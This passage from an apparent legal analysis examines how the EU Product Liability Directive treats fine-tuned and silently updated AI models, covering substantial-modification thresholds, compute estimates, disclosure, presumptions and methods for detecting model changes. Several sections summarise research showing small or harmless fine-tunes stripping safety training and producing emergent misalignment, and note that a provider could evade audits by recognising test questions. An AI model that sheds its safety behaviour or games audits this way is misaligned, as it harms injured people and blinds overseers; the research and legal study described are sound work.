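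- it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee;
- it makes the product dangerous in a new or different way, or more dangerous than before.

Retraining a home assistant to understand dialect changes its performance, but it counts as a substantial modification only if it also makes the assistant more dangerous.

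The general test closely follows the Commission's Blue Guide, which treats an overhauled product as new under much the same conditions. The Commission wrote that passage for ordinary goods, and it fits foundation models less well because their providers cannot list every danger in advance.

If a relevant safety law sets a threshold and a change falls below it, the court does not reach the general test, however dangerous the change was. A defendant may therefore gain by arguing that a safety law with a high threshold is the relevant one. The directive does not define "relevant", but the most sensible reading is that a safety law is relevant only if it deals with the kind of danger that caused the harm. If two laws are relevant and only one treats the change as substantial, Article 4(18)(a) favours the injured person, because it does not require the change to be substantial under every relevant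 law.

### The thresholds in three safety laws

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers consumer products to the extent that no more specific EU safety law does. Under its Article 13, a physical or digital change is substantial if it affects the product's safety, the initial risk assessment did not foresee it, and it alters or increases the danger. Changes that consumers make for their own use do not count. This test is nearly the same as the general one, so for consumer products it makes little difference which one a court applies.

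Whether the regulation covers a bare model is less clear, because it applies to items that consumers are meant or likely to use. A finished home assistant clearly qualifies, but a file of weights that mostly software companies download may not. If it doesn't, whether fine-tuning the weights was substantial would probably depend on the general test.

The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. If the provider documents from the start that a system will keep learning within certain limits, learning within those limits is not a substantial modification.

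Only high-risk systems need this assessment, so the definition has little bearing on ordinary products. A company that fine-tunes a general chatbot to rank job applicants could make it high-risk. datalawgy explains in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that anyone who changes a system's purpose in this way can take on a provider's duties. The home assistant is probably not high-risk, so a court hearing the guest's claim would have little reason to use the AI Act's definition.

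Timing also limits the definition's use. The rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classified by their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that fall under other product laws, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, when CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* appeared. A court hearing a claim over a fire in early 2027 will have a definition referring to requirements that do not yet apply.

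Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a change is substantial if it affects compliance with the Act's security requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. Most of the Act's duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Commission published guidance on 27 July 2026 and describes it as non-binding in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

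An earlier version, the European Commission's *CRA draft guidance*, gives examples that apply easily to AI products. In one, an update lets a dashboard control machines when it previously only displayed their data. The Commission considers this substantial because the product's purpose has changed from monitoring to control. A home assistant that reports the temperature and later gains the ability to switch on heaters would be similar. In another example, a manufacturer sells a monitoring system with its automatic controls disabled, having already assessed their risks and designed safeguards. The Commission does not consider it a substantial modification when the manufacturer later enables them.

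Small changes can also be substantial modifications. Under the draft, adding a "remember me" button that keeps users logged in counts as one if the manufacturer never assessed the risk that someone might steal the stored login. The draft says the assessment of whether a change is substantial should "not be based on the scale or complexity of the change". Likewise, in a passage of the final guidance quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, a security update that adds no new risk and does not change the product's purpose is not substantial, "even where that update may introduce significant technical changes".

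This approach suits fine-tuning well, but the Act covers only cybersecurity. Its threshold is relevant if fine-tuning makes a model more likely to obey instructions hidden in a web page, but not if it makes the model mistake a guest's remark for an order. A company could argue that its change falls below the Act's threshold and so the court cannot use the general test. If that argument succeeded, a cybersecurity law would protect companies from claims over ordinary malfunctions, which is a strong reason to apply the safety law that covers the danger involved.

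The Act also leaves out most hosted models. Software that users access remotely is outside its scope unless it supports a product on the user's side. Even then, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, the product's manufacturer must have designed the remote software or had it developed under their responsibility. In the silent-update case, the provider designed the model for thousands of customers, so the model is probably not part of the assistant under the Act. The Directive covers hosted models, and the general test would probably decide whether the provider's update was substantial.

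The Directive leaves open whether each download of a program is a separate placing on the market, but the July guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act has some bearing on the question. Orrick reports that later downloads of the same version are not separate placings under that Act. Variants with different components or functions, however, are distinct products. A provider that publishes a general model and a version fine-tuned for household use would therefore have released two products, whether or not the fine-tuning was a substantial modification. The guidance does not govern the Directive, but a court may find its treatment of downloads persuasive because the two laws define placing on the market in similar terms.

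### One third of the original training compute

The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models, its term for foundation models, to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Legislators did not specify when someone who modifies such a model takes on these duties, but the Commission did in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

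The guidelines measure computation in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications, and give an approximation for large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four to calculate how the weights should change.

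Suppose the original model has 70 billion weights and took 10²⁵ operations to train. The threshold is then about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If the small company's 4,000 examples are each 250 tokens long and it runs through them three times, it trains on 3 million tokens. The fine-tuning takes 6 × 70 billion × 3 million operations, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁸. The threshold is roughly 2.6 million times higher.

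A much larger fine-tune, using 10²¹ operations, would need about 3 million examples of the same length and would also fall short of the threshold, by a factor of about 3,300. To reach the threshold, the company would have to train on about 8 trillion tokens, far more text than any company has about its customers' heaters. The guidelines allow estimates an error of 30 per cent, which is too small to change these results.

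A modifier that cannot find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model uses a fixed threshold instead. If the original model has systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is again about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. For other models it is about 3.3 × 10²², and the small company would use about 1/26,000 of that. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present. It set the threshold relative to the original model because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more computation, and because it did not want to discourage changes to small models.

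These are reasonable grounds for deciding who should write documentation, since regulators and copyright holders may want to know what data a company used when it trained on trillions of tokens. But they don't help determine whether the changed model is more likely to cause physical harm.

### Whether the one-third line binds a court

The one-third threshold in the Commission's guidelines does not bind a court deciding a liability claim. The Commission states that the guidelines are "not applicable to other Union laws, including on liability". They are not binding even under the AI Act, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Article 4(18)(a) also refers to thresholds in safety *rules*, and the AI Act's rules contain none for modified models.

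The Commission calls its threshold indicative, and a modification can change a model significantly without reaching it. A modifier could still cite the threshold as evidence that the Commission's experts do not expect a smaller fine-tune to change a model significantly, but that would overstate the guidelines. The guidelines also concern significant change in the model as a whole, and a model could keep all its general abilities while becoming much worse at recognising when nobody has asked for heat.

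Importing the line would also leave it unclear who is responsible for modifications below it. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), neither the AI Act nor the guidelines specify this. Orrick infers that responsibility stays with the original provider, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. It advises providers to require reports on modifications and reserve audit rights by contract. That may work for a provider with a few hundred business customers, but a provider of open weights does not know who is modifying its model. Under the Directive, it can also escape liability for a defect that others introduced outside its control. Orrick also notes that the guidelines do not specify whether several small modifications by the same company should be counted together.

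Under the guidelines, any later training by the provider or on its behalf counts as part of the same model, however much computation it uses and even if the model is already on the market. Only a modification by another company can create a new model. A provider that released a model in November 2026 might cite this to argue that a large update in 2027 did not create a new product, so the 1985 rules still applied.

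That argument uses the Commission's broad notion of a model against its purpose. The Commission adopted it so that a provider's duties, including the duty to keep assessing systemic risk, would continue throughout the model's life, not so that providers could stay under the older, narrower liability rules. Article 4(18) of the Directive also applies the same definition of substantial modification to the manufacturer's own changes and to those of others. DataGuidance notes that the rule that a substantial update creates a new product also covers an AI system that changes substantially through continuous learning.

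### What small fine-tunes did in experiments

Researchers have repeatedly shown that the amount of training is a poor measure of the danger it introduces. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2, which their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Ten training examples chosen to do harm were enough to undo much of that safety training.

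Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe, and this result matters more for ordinary companies. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on a public collection of about 50,000 everyday instructions and answers, then sent the models 330 harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers rose from about 5 to about 32 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3 to about 16 per cent for Llama 2. A company that only wanted a more helpful assistant could have caused the same increase in harmful answers without noticing, because the model would still have done its ordinary work well.

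This fine-tuning would have fallen far below the one-third threshold. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so the Commission's formula gives about 8.4 × 10²² operations for the smallest version, and a third of that is 2.8 × 10²². If the everyday examples averaged 100 tokens, one pass through them took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than 1/100,000 of that threshold. The 8.4 × 10²² operations used in the original training are also slightly below the 10²³ above which the Commission presumes that a language model is general-purpose, so the guidelines might not have covered the model at all.

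In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed the effect much less often.

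Two comparisons in the study are relevant to the legal test. A copy fine-tuned on secure code stayed well behaved, and so did one trained on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class. All three copies received a similar amount of training, but only one became dangerous. The number of examples mattered to some extent, since a model trained on only 500 different examples was much less affected, but whether the model became hostile at all depended on the content of the examples.

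Follow-up work widened the discrepancy. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights, and in a 14-billion-weight model using the smallest possible form of low-rank adaptation. In January 2026, *Nature* published a new version of the insecure-code study, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. It reports misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models and finds that the problem persists in newer, more capable ones.

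Small amounts of training can also reduce a danger. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned models damaged in this way on a few hundred harmless examples, which largely restored their good behaviour. A test based on computation treats the repair and the damage alike. The general test distinguishes them, because a change that makes a product safer neither creates a hazard nor raises the level of risk.

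The experiments are limited as evidence about heaters. They mostly measured what models wrote in conversation, not what they did with appliances, and the 20 per cent figure comes from questions the researchers selected because the answers were striking. The rate was considerably lower on a wider set of questions. Also, a model that mistakes a remark for an order has misunderstood, which is different from being hostile or willing to help criminals. The studies do not show that a typical fine-tune makes an assistant dangerous, but they do show that a court cannot infer safety from a fine-tune's small size or harmless-looking training data.

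### What a provider foresees

The general test therefore suits compensation better than the one-third line, but its first condition is hard to apply to AI models. A change is substantial only if the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it. The provider of an open-weight model knows that others will fine-tune it, and may write in its documentation that "developers may adapt the model to any task and should expect its behaviour to change". If that sentence were enough to make a change foreseen, no fine-tune would be substantial.

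The Cyber Resilience Act examples suggest a stricter reading. The manufacturer that later enabled automatic controls had already described that function, assessed its risks and built safeguards such as a human override. On that reading, a provider has foreseen fine-tuning for heating control only if it considered what could go wrong when a model controls heaters and addressed those risks. A general remark that people will change the model would not be enough.

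Foreseeing a modification may also count against a provider, because courts consider foreseeable use when they decide whether a product was defective. A provider that expected households to fine-tune its model, and knew that harmless data could weaken the model's caution, will find it harder to argue that it had no duty to make the model more robust. The case against the provider has limits, since no provider can yet make a model that keeps its safety training through every possible modification. But the provider could at least publish a warning and a set of test questions.

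If a provider never made a risk assessment, the change cannot have been foreseen in one, so the first condition depends only on whether the model's performance, purpose or type changed. Fine-tuning almost always changes performance, because that is the reason for doing it. Whether it counts as a substantial modification therefore depends mostly on the second condition.

### How much additional danger is enough

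The general test sets no minimum for the increase in risk, so on a literal reading a model that switches the heater on 31 times in 1,000 casual remarks is more dangerous than one that does so 30 times. No measurement could reliably detect that difference. At an error rate of about 3 per cent, two runs of 1,000 remarks through the same unchanged model will commonly differ by about 8 errors. A rise from 30 to 35 may therefore be chance, but a rise from 30 to 140 cannot reasonably be explained that way. Courts will probably ask for an increase that is measurable and serious enough to matter to a resident, although the Directive requires only an increase.

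A new hazard is easier to recognise than an increased one. If a company connects a text-only model to a heater, it creates a new risk of fire, even if the model's error rate stays the same. The company has then done more than fine-tune the model, because it has built a new product around it.

A fine-tune can also increase a risk that has nothing to do with the accident. If the 4,000 household examples make an assistant more likely to recommend dangerous medicines, the fine-tune is substantial, but the modifier still has the defence for unaffected parts if an old fault in the code then causes a fire. Because of this defence, the definition can be broad without making companies pay for harm caused by parts their modifications didn't affect.

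| Rule | What counts | Applies from | The fine-tune on 4,000 household requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | An unforeseen change that affects safety and alters or increases the danger | December 2024 | Probably substantial, if the model is a consumer product |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose | December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably not covered |
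| Cyber Resilience Act | A change that affects security compliance or alters the assessed purpose | December 2027 | Substantial if it makes attacks easier or changes the purpose |
| Commission guidelines on general-purpose models | As an indicator, more than a third of the original training compute | August 2025 | About 2.6 million times too small |
| General test in the Directive | An unforeseen change in performance, purpose or type that alters or increases the danger | After 8 December 2026 | Probably substantial |

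The one-third line lets a company calculate its legal position before it starts training. Under the general test, the company must measure the model's behaviour before and after the change, and it may overlook a danger it did not think to test for. Certainty matters to a regulator that must tell thousands of companies which forms to file. In a claim for compensation, the same line would disadvantage people injured by small changes, who would have one fewer defendant to sue.

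### Where each party would draw the line

In the fine-tuning case, the guest can claim against the small company whether or not the fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification, because the company sells the assistant under its own name. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the final guidance on that act similarly treats someone who assembles bought-in or adapted components into a new product under their own name as the manufacturer of the whole product, not as a modifier.

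Whether fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification matters if the facts change slightly. Suppose the small company buys 500 finished assistants from a larger maker, fine-tunes their models on the same 4,000 requests without the maker's approval, and resells them under the maker's name, and a guest is burned. In tests, the original model switched the heater on 30 times in 1,000 casual remarks, and the fine-tuned one did so 140 times.

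The guest would argue that any measurable increase in danger makes fine-tuning a substantial modification. A low threshold would not weaken the guest's claim, since it adds the reseller as a defendant without removing anyone. The maker's later-defect defence depends on its control and on when the defect arose, not on the size of the change. The maker may still be liable for the 30 errors that the model made from the start.

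The reseller would argue for a high threshold for substantial modification. It would cite the tiny amount of computation used, the fact that the maker designed its model for fine-tuning, and the Cyber Resilience Act, since no attacker was involved. The argument about computation fails on the text of the guidelines. The argument that the maker foresaw fine-tuning is stronger, but only if the maker had assessed this use and not merely allowed for it. Given the test results, a court should find the modification substantial.

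The maker would side with the guest on this point, because a second liable company can share the cost. It would argue the opposite about its own update to an assistant released before 9 December 2026, since the Directive would cover that assistant only if the update were substantial. A provider of foundation models has the same two interests. If its lawyers argue in one case that fine-tuning on 4,000 examples substantially modified a model, they will struggle to argue in another that a far larger retraining did not.

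## Proving which version, and whose change, caused the harm

Even under strict liability, where injured people don't have to prove carelessness, they still have to prove what happened. An original model's 30 errors can be compared with a fine-tuned model's 140 only while someone still has both models, along with the instructions and code that ran with them. A fire may destroy the assistant, and its maker may have overwritten the weights. The provider of a hosted model may have replaced it twice before a lawyer first asks about it.

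### The burden of proof and the right to evidence

Under Article 10(1) of the Directive, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. National law sets the standard of proof, which is often a high degree of probability, according to recital 48. The European Parliament and Council left the burden of proof on the claimant but lightened it, because manufacturers know how their products work and injured people usually do not.

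Article 9 requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. In the silent-update case, a fire investigator's report pointing to the heater and a resident's statement that the assistant had always understood the same question before should be enough. The provider cannot hand over 40 million lines of raw server records and leave the family to search them. Under recital 42, disclosure includes documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or sorting existing evidence. The court can also require the evidence to be presented in an easily understandable form, if the cost is proportionate.

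Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document or attend a hearing. A provider is unlikely to have to give its weights to the family's lawyer. Instead, a court could probably let an independent expert send test questions to the old and new versions on the provider's own computers.

The German Chamber of Industry and Commerce (DIHK) objected in its *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the disclosure rules in the German bill contradict basic principles of civil procedure. It expected that companies would need elaborate documentation to protect themselves against fishing for evidence. The plausibility requirement partly answers this objection, because a claimant who has only a suspicion cannot obtain disclosure.

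The right to evidence applies only between the parties to a lawsuit. If the family sues only the app maker, the provider is a third party. The European Union left disclosure by third parties, disclosure before a lawsuit, and penalties for refusing to disclose to national law (recital 43), so it is safer to sue both companies at once. Defendants can also demand evidence from the claimant. The app maker might ask for electricity-meter readings or the resident's phone to check whether someone had switched the heater on by hand.

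### When courts presume a defect

Under Article 10(2), a court must presume that the product was defective if any of these conditions is met:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose under Article 9;
- the claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

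The rule on obvious malfunctions should help most in claims against the company that sold the assistant. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. An assistant that turns on a heater when someone asks whether it is on is nearly as clear a case. But the family still has to show that the assistant turned the heater on, and the best evidence is the assistant's log.

Once the family has established the defect, Article 10(3) requires the court to presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. A fire is a typical result of a heater running when nobody expects it.

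Article 10(4) covers cases that remain too hard to prove even after disclosure. If a claimant faces excessive difficulties, particularly because of technical complexity, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that whichever it presumes is likely. Recital 48 gives two examples of such complexity: machine learning, and causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. Claimants must argue that the difficulty exists but need not prove it. The Directive does not define "likely", so courts in different countries may apply it differently.

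The Court of Justice had already moved in this direction under the 1985 rules. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), in which the court allowed national judges to infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a vaccine was defective and caused the harm, even without scientific consensus. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the court allowed all pacemakers in a group to be treated as defective because that group had an unusually high failure rate, much as recital 30 now allows for a production series.

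The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. The app maker could produce a record showing that the heater's own timer had switched it on. The provider could offer an expert access to both versions to counter the claim that proof is excessively difficult. Even a company that failed to disclose evidence may try to rebut the resulting presumption, but a court would have good reason to distrust its favourable test results while it withholds the underlying records.

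The presumptions are less useful for identifying whose change caused the defect. A claimant suing the company that sold the assistant does not need to know this, because that company is liable for the whole product. But a claim against the model's provider requires a defect in the model. If the provider defies a disclosure order, the court presumes that "the product" was defective, which could mean the assistant or the model. Reading it as the model makes more sense, because a presumption about the assistant would not establish the provider's liability.

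### Why a fault is hard to reproduce

The same question can produce different answers, because the software usually picks each next fragment of text at random, in proportion to the calculated probabilities. If a version mistakes "is the heater on?" for an order 3 per cent of the time, a single replay would look normal 97 times in 100. Even 100 replays would miss the fault about one time in 20, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. With 1,000 replays, an expert could expect about 30 errors.

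The expert also has to test the model with the settings the app used. Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful (*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*). One of the models reasons in writing before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a copy trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training data were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights produced worse answers as the harmful share grew. An app maker might switch reasoning off to save money, and a provider that tested with reasoning on could then show the court clean results that are weak evidence of how the assistant in the burned house behaved.

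Kaplan also compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance. An expert should do this before concluding that two versions differ.

The fault may lie outside the weights, in the system instructions or the infrastructure. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that unauthorised or faulty changes to the system instructions altered xAI's chatbot Grok on X three times in 2025. In the same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded up to 16 per cent of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model and went undetected for weeks. According to the survey *LAAF* (2026), developers cannot locate and patch a language model's errors as they would an ordinary bug.

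### Detecting changes from outside

Researchers have been measuring changes in hosted models for several years. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested whether the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 could identify which of 1,000 numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent. Half of the numbers were prime, and the June version labelled almost every number composite, so it did about as well as random guessing. The older GPT-3.5 improved from 50 to 76 per cent over the same period. Random variation explains only a little of these changes. According to Kaplan, repeated answers from the same version disagreed 2.8 per cent of the time for one model and 7 per cent for the other. The researchers could test the versions side by side because OpenAI had kept both available under dated names.

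*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) includes a comparison that is closer to a silent update, because the model's name stayed the same. When testers first ran a benchmark on ChatGPT-5 in mid-August 2025, harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one. Researchers repeated the test in early October and found roughly the reverse. Results for the older GPT-4o had barely changed, so a fault in the test probably doesn't explain the difference.

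Continuous monitoring can help to date such a change. Some companies that host models return the probabilities of the most likely next pieces of text with each answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent hosted models the letter "x" every hour and compared the average probabilities over successive days. They used averages because the probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, partly due to other requests the computer processes at the same time.

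In a trial on 290 deliberately altered copies of five open-weight models, this method gave an altered copy a higher score than an unaltered one 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It was much worse at detecting brief fine-tuning by low-rank adaptation, which changes the weights very little. Hourly checks on one model would cost about 14 cents a year.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular company, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year, but had no independent confirmation of them. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. A claimant with a plausible case could use Article 9 to get such details.

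Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, most of which were hosted by companies that had not trained them. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes. A hosting firm may therefore have made the silent update, and the family would need that firm's records as well as the developer's.

Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned probabilities. The method in the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues avoids this limit by using inputs for which two possible answers are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the model can change the answer. It can raise false alarms, because an unchanged model that is equally likely to give either answer will give the same one in all three tries a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½). The researchers therefore used up to five such inputs for each endpoint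 and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. A public notice directly confirmed one of these changes. On 29 January, the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

Other researchers try to identify which model is answering, which matters if an app maker buys access through a reseller. The method in *KBF* (2026) detected all 155 substitutions in a test covering 16 endpoints, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks on unchanged models. But 16 checks are few. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 17 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers statistically different from those of OpenAI's own service. If an app built on such a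 reseller's service were involved in a harm such as a fire, its maker might find that the provider it wanted to sue had never supplied the model.

A provider can challenge this kind of evidence because a statistical difference in output does not prove that the model changed. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest companies also alter output through undocumented settings. A provider could also evade a test by recognising its questions and answering them with the original model, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed questions without a detectable pattern, but their test requires an authentic copy of the model for comparison, which outsiders have only if the weights are open.

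Even a reliable alarm shows only that something changed, since the most sensitive methods detect a single step of harmless fine-tuning. In the silent-update case, an alarm in June would help the family make its claim plausible and ask for the right records, but the family would still need other evidence that the change made the model misread questions.

### Telling the base model's fault from the fine-tune's

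Running both models on the same inputs, as Hacker and Holweg propose, is the most direct way to attribute a fault. But this gives error rates, and a court has to decide what caused one fire. Suppose the original model mistakes 30 remarks in 1,000 for orders, and the fine-tuned model mistakes the same 30 and another 110. If the court knows only that the fine-tuned model started the fire by mistaking a remark for an order, the chance that the original model would have made the same mistake is 30 in 140, or 21 per cent. The guest would struggle to show that this was likely. If a log preserves the exact words, an expert can run them through the original model many times. It might switch on the heater in 900 of 1,000 tries or in none, and either result would be much stronger evidence than the 21 per cent figure.

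Researchers have also tried to separate the two contributions inside the model. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, run an input through the fine-tuned model and calculate at each layer what the original model would have added. The remainder is the contribution of fine-tuning. The method adds up each part over all layers and compares their sizes:

TuCo = F / (F + P)

If the fine-tuning part has size F and the original part has size P, the score is F/(F + P), so an F of 3 and a P of 9 give 0.25. In seven open-weight models, the score fell when attackers tricked the models into giving harmful answers, apparently because the attacks weakened the effect of the developers' own safety training. The score measures how much fine-tuning contributed, not whether the contribution was good or bad, so a court should not treat a high score as a sign of blame.

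Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) provide evidence closer to causal in *Delta-Crosscoder*. They compared the internal activity of original and fine-tuned models, identified patterns specific to fine-tuning, and then strengthened or weakened those patterns to see whether behaviour changed. This worked in ten test models with 1 to 9 billion weights. They also tried the patterns on the original models, because earlier research had found harmful tendencies that already existed in original models but became active only after fine-tuning.

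Blame is harder to assign if fine-tuning wore away a model's safety training instead of teaching it new behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this seemed to happen to a model fine-tuned on insecure code, which assigned harmful answers about the same probability as it had before its safety training. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data. Researchers could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with at least 97.7 per cent accuracy by reading the models' internal activity, even in a model that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests.

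A provider could use these results to argue that it released a safe model and the modifier removed the safeguard. That is the better argument about which change caused the harm, because the modified model should be compared with the model the provider released, not with an earlier stage of its training. The claimant can still argue that the released model should have been more robust.

The training examples can be evidence too. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that traced bad answers to the harmful training examples behind them with nearly 100 per cent precision, in a test that mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 harmless ones. If the modifier no longer has the examples, the model's weights may still reveal what they were about. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports such traces in 33 models built on seven originals.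 An AI agent given the internal differences between the original and fine-tuned models identified the general aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces.

These methods worked on small or medium-sized models with planted behaviour, not on household appliances. In a real case they would probably supplement a replay of the guest's words.

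### Records in the silent-update case

The provider holds most of the evidence in this case.

| Record | Holder | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| The resident's words, the text sent to the model and the command it returned, with times | App maker, on its servers or in the burned device | Whether the assistant switched on the heater, and whether the model or the app maker's code made the mistake |
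| Which version answered the request | Provider | Whether the update was already in use |
| Dates of changes to weights, instructions, filters and settings | Provider | What changed in June |
| Working copies of both versions | Provider | Whether the update introduced the fault |
| Test results from before the update | Provider | Whether the provider had seen the fault |

If the provider has these records and withholds them, the court presumes a defect. If it never kept them, the position is less clear. Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and recital 42 requires a company to organise its existing evidence but not to recreate what is missing. On this reading, a provider that never kept records escapes the presumption.

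The Directive closes part of this gap. Under recital 46, courts presume a defect if a product lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. That helps with high-risk AI systems once the AI Act's logging rules apply, but probably not with a home assistant. The family can still rely on Article 10(4), arguing that the missing records make proof excessively difficult. It then needs to show only that a defect in the updated model is likely. Evidence that the assistant worked properly until June and made its mistake in July, with an outside monitor's alarm in between, would support that. The provider also needs records because it has to prove its own defences.

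If the app maker kept no log or the only copy burned, the provider may have its own copy of the request. Providers may delete customers' requests after a few weeks, partly to protect privacy. The family has three years to sue but may have much less time to save this evidence, so its lawyer should immediately write to both companies asking them to keep their records. If a company deletes the records after receiving the letter, national law determines the penalty.

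### Records in the fine-tuning case

In the fine-tuning case, copies of the evidence are in more hands.

| Record | Holder | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| The exact original version | Small company, the provider and anyone else who downloaded it | Whether the original model had the fault |
| The fine-tuned weights | Small company and every household with the same version | Whether fine-tuning added to the fault |
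| The 4,000 training examples | Small company | Whether the examples taught the mistake |
| The assistant's instructions and code | Small company and, in part, each device | Whether the mistake came from outside the model |
| The guest's words and the resulting command | The burned device, or the small company's servers | What to replay |

The guest needs little of this evidence to claim against the small company, which is liable for the whole assistant. The records matter more to the company, because it will probably recover nothing from the provider if it cannot show that the original model would have made the same mistake.

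They also matter to the guest if the company cannot pay and the guest turns to the provider for the remaining 260,000 euros. If the company has closed and its servers are gone, another customer's device may still contain the assistant's instructions, which are needed for a fair replay. The guest can also ask the court to order disclosure of the provider's pre-release tests and of other developers' complaints about the same mistake.

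The provider may find it harder to get the small company's records, because Article 9 lets a defendant demand evidence from the claimant but not from another defendant. The provider therefore has to rely on national law or on the records the guest obtains. Without the fine-tuned weights and training examples, the provider can test its own model but cannot easily show what the small company's training changed.

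## How liability affects the release and updating of models

Companies that expect claims like these can prepare by testing updates, keeping old versions and telling customers what has changed. Providers of hosted models did some of this before the Directive, mainly because business customers want products that behave consistently over time. Their published policies show how much protection customers have now and where liability might change it.

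### Fixed versions and notice of withdrawal

OpenAI gives many of its models both a dated and an undated name. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models the company is withdrawing, lists "gpt-4" beside "gpt-4-0613", the dated version it points to. An app maker that wants its assistant to stay the same requests the dated version.

Google divides its Gemini model names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. It advises developers to use a stable model for most finished apps, and says that these "usually don't change". A name ending in "latest" always points to the newest release, which may be experimental. In an earlier version of its guide, Google promised two weeks' notice by email before each change to the model behind such a name. It now promises this only for "breaking changes", which programmers normally take to mean changes that stop customers' code from working. An updated model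 that mistakes questions for orders still returns correctly formatted commands, so the silent-update case could happen under this policy without any email.

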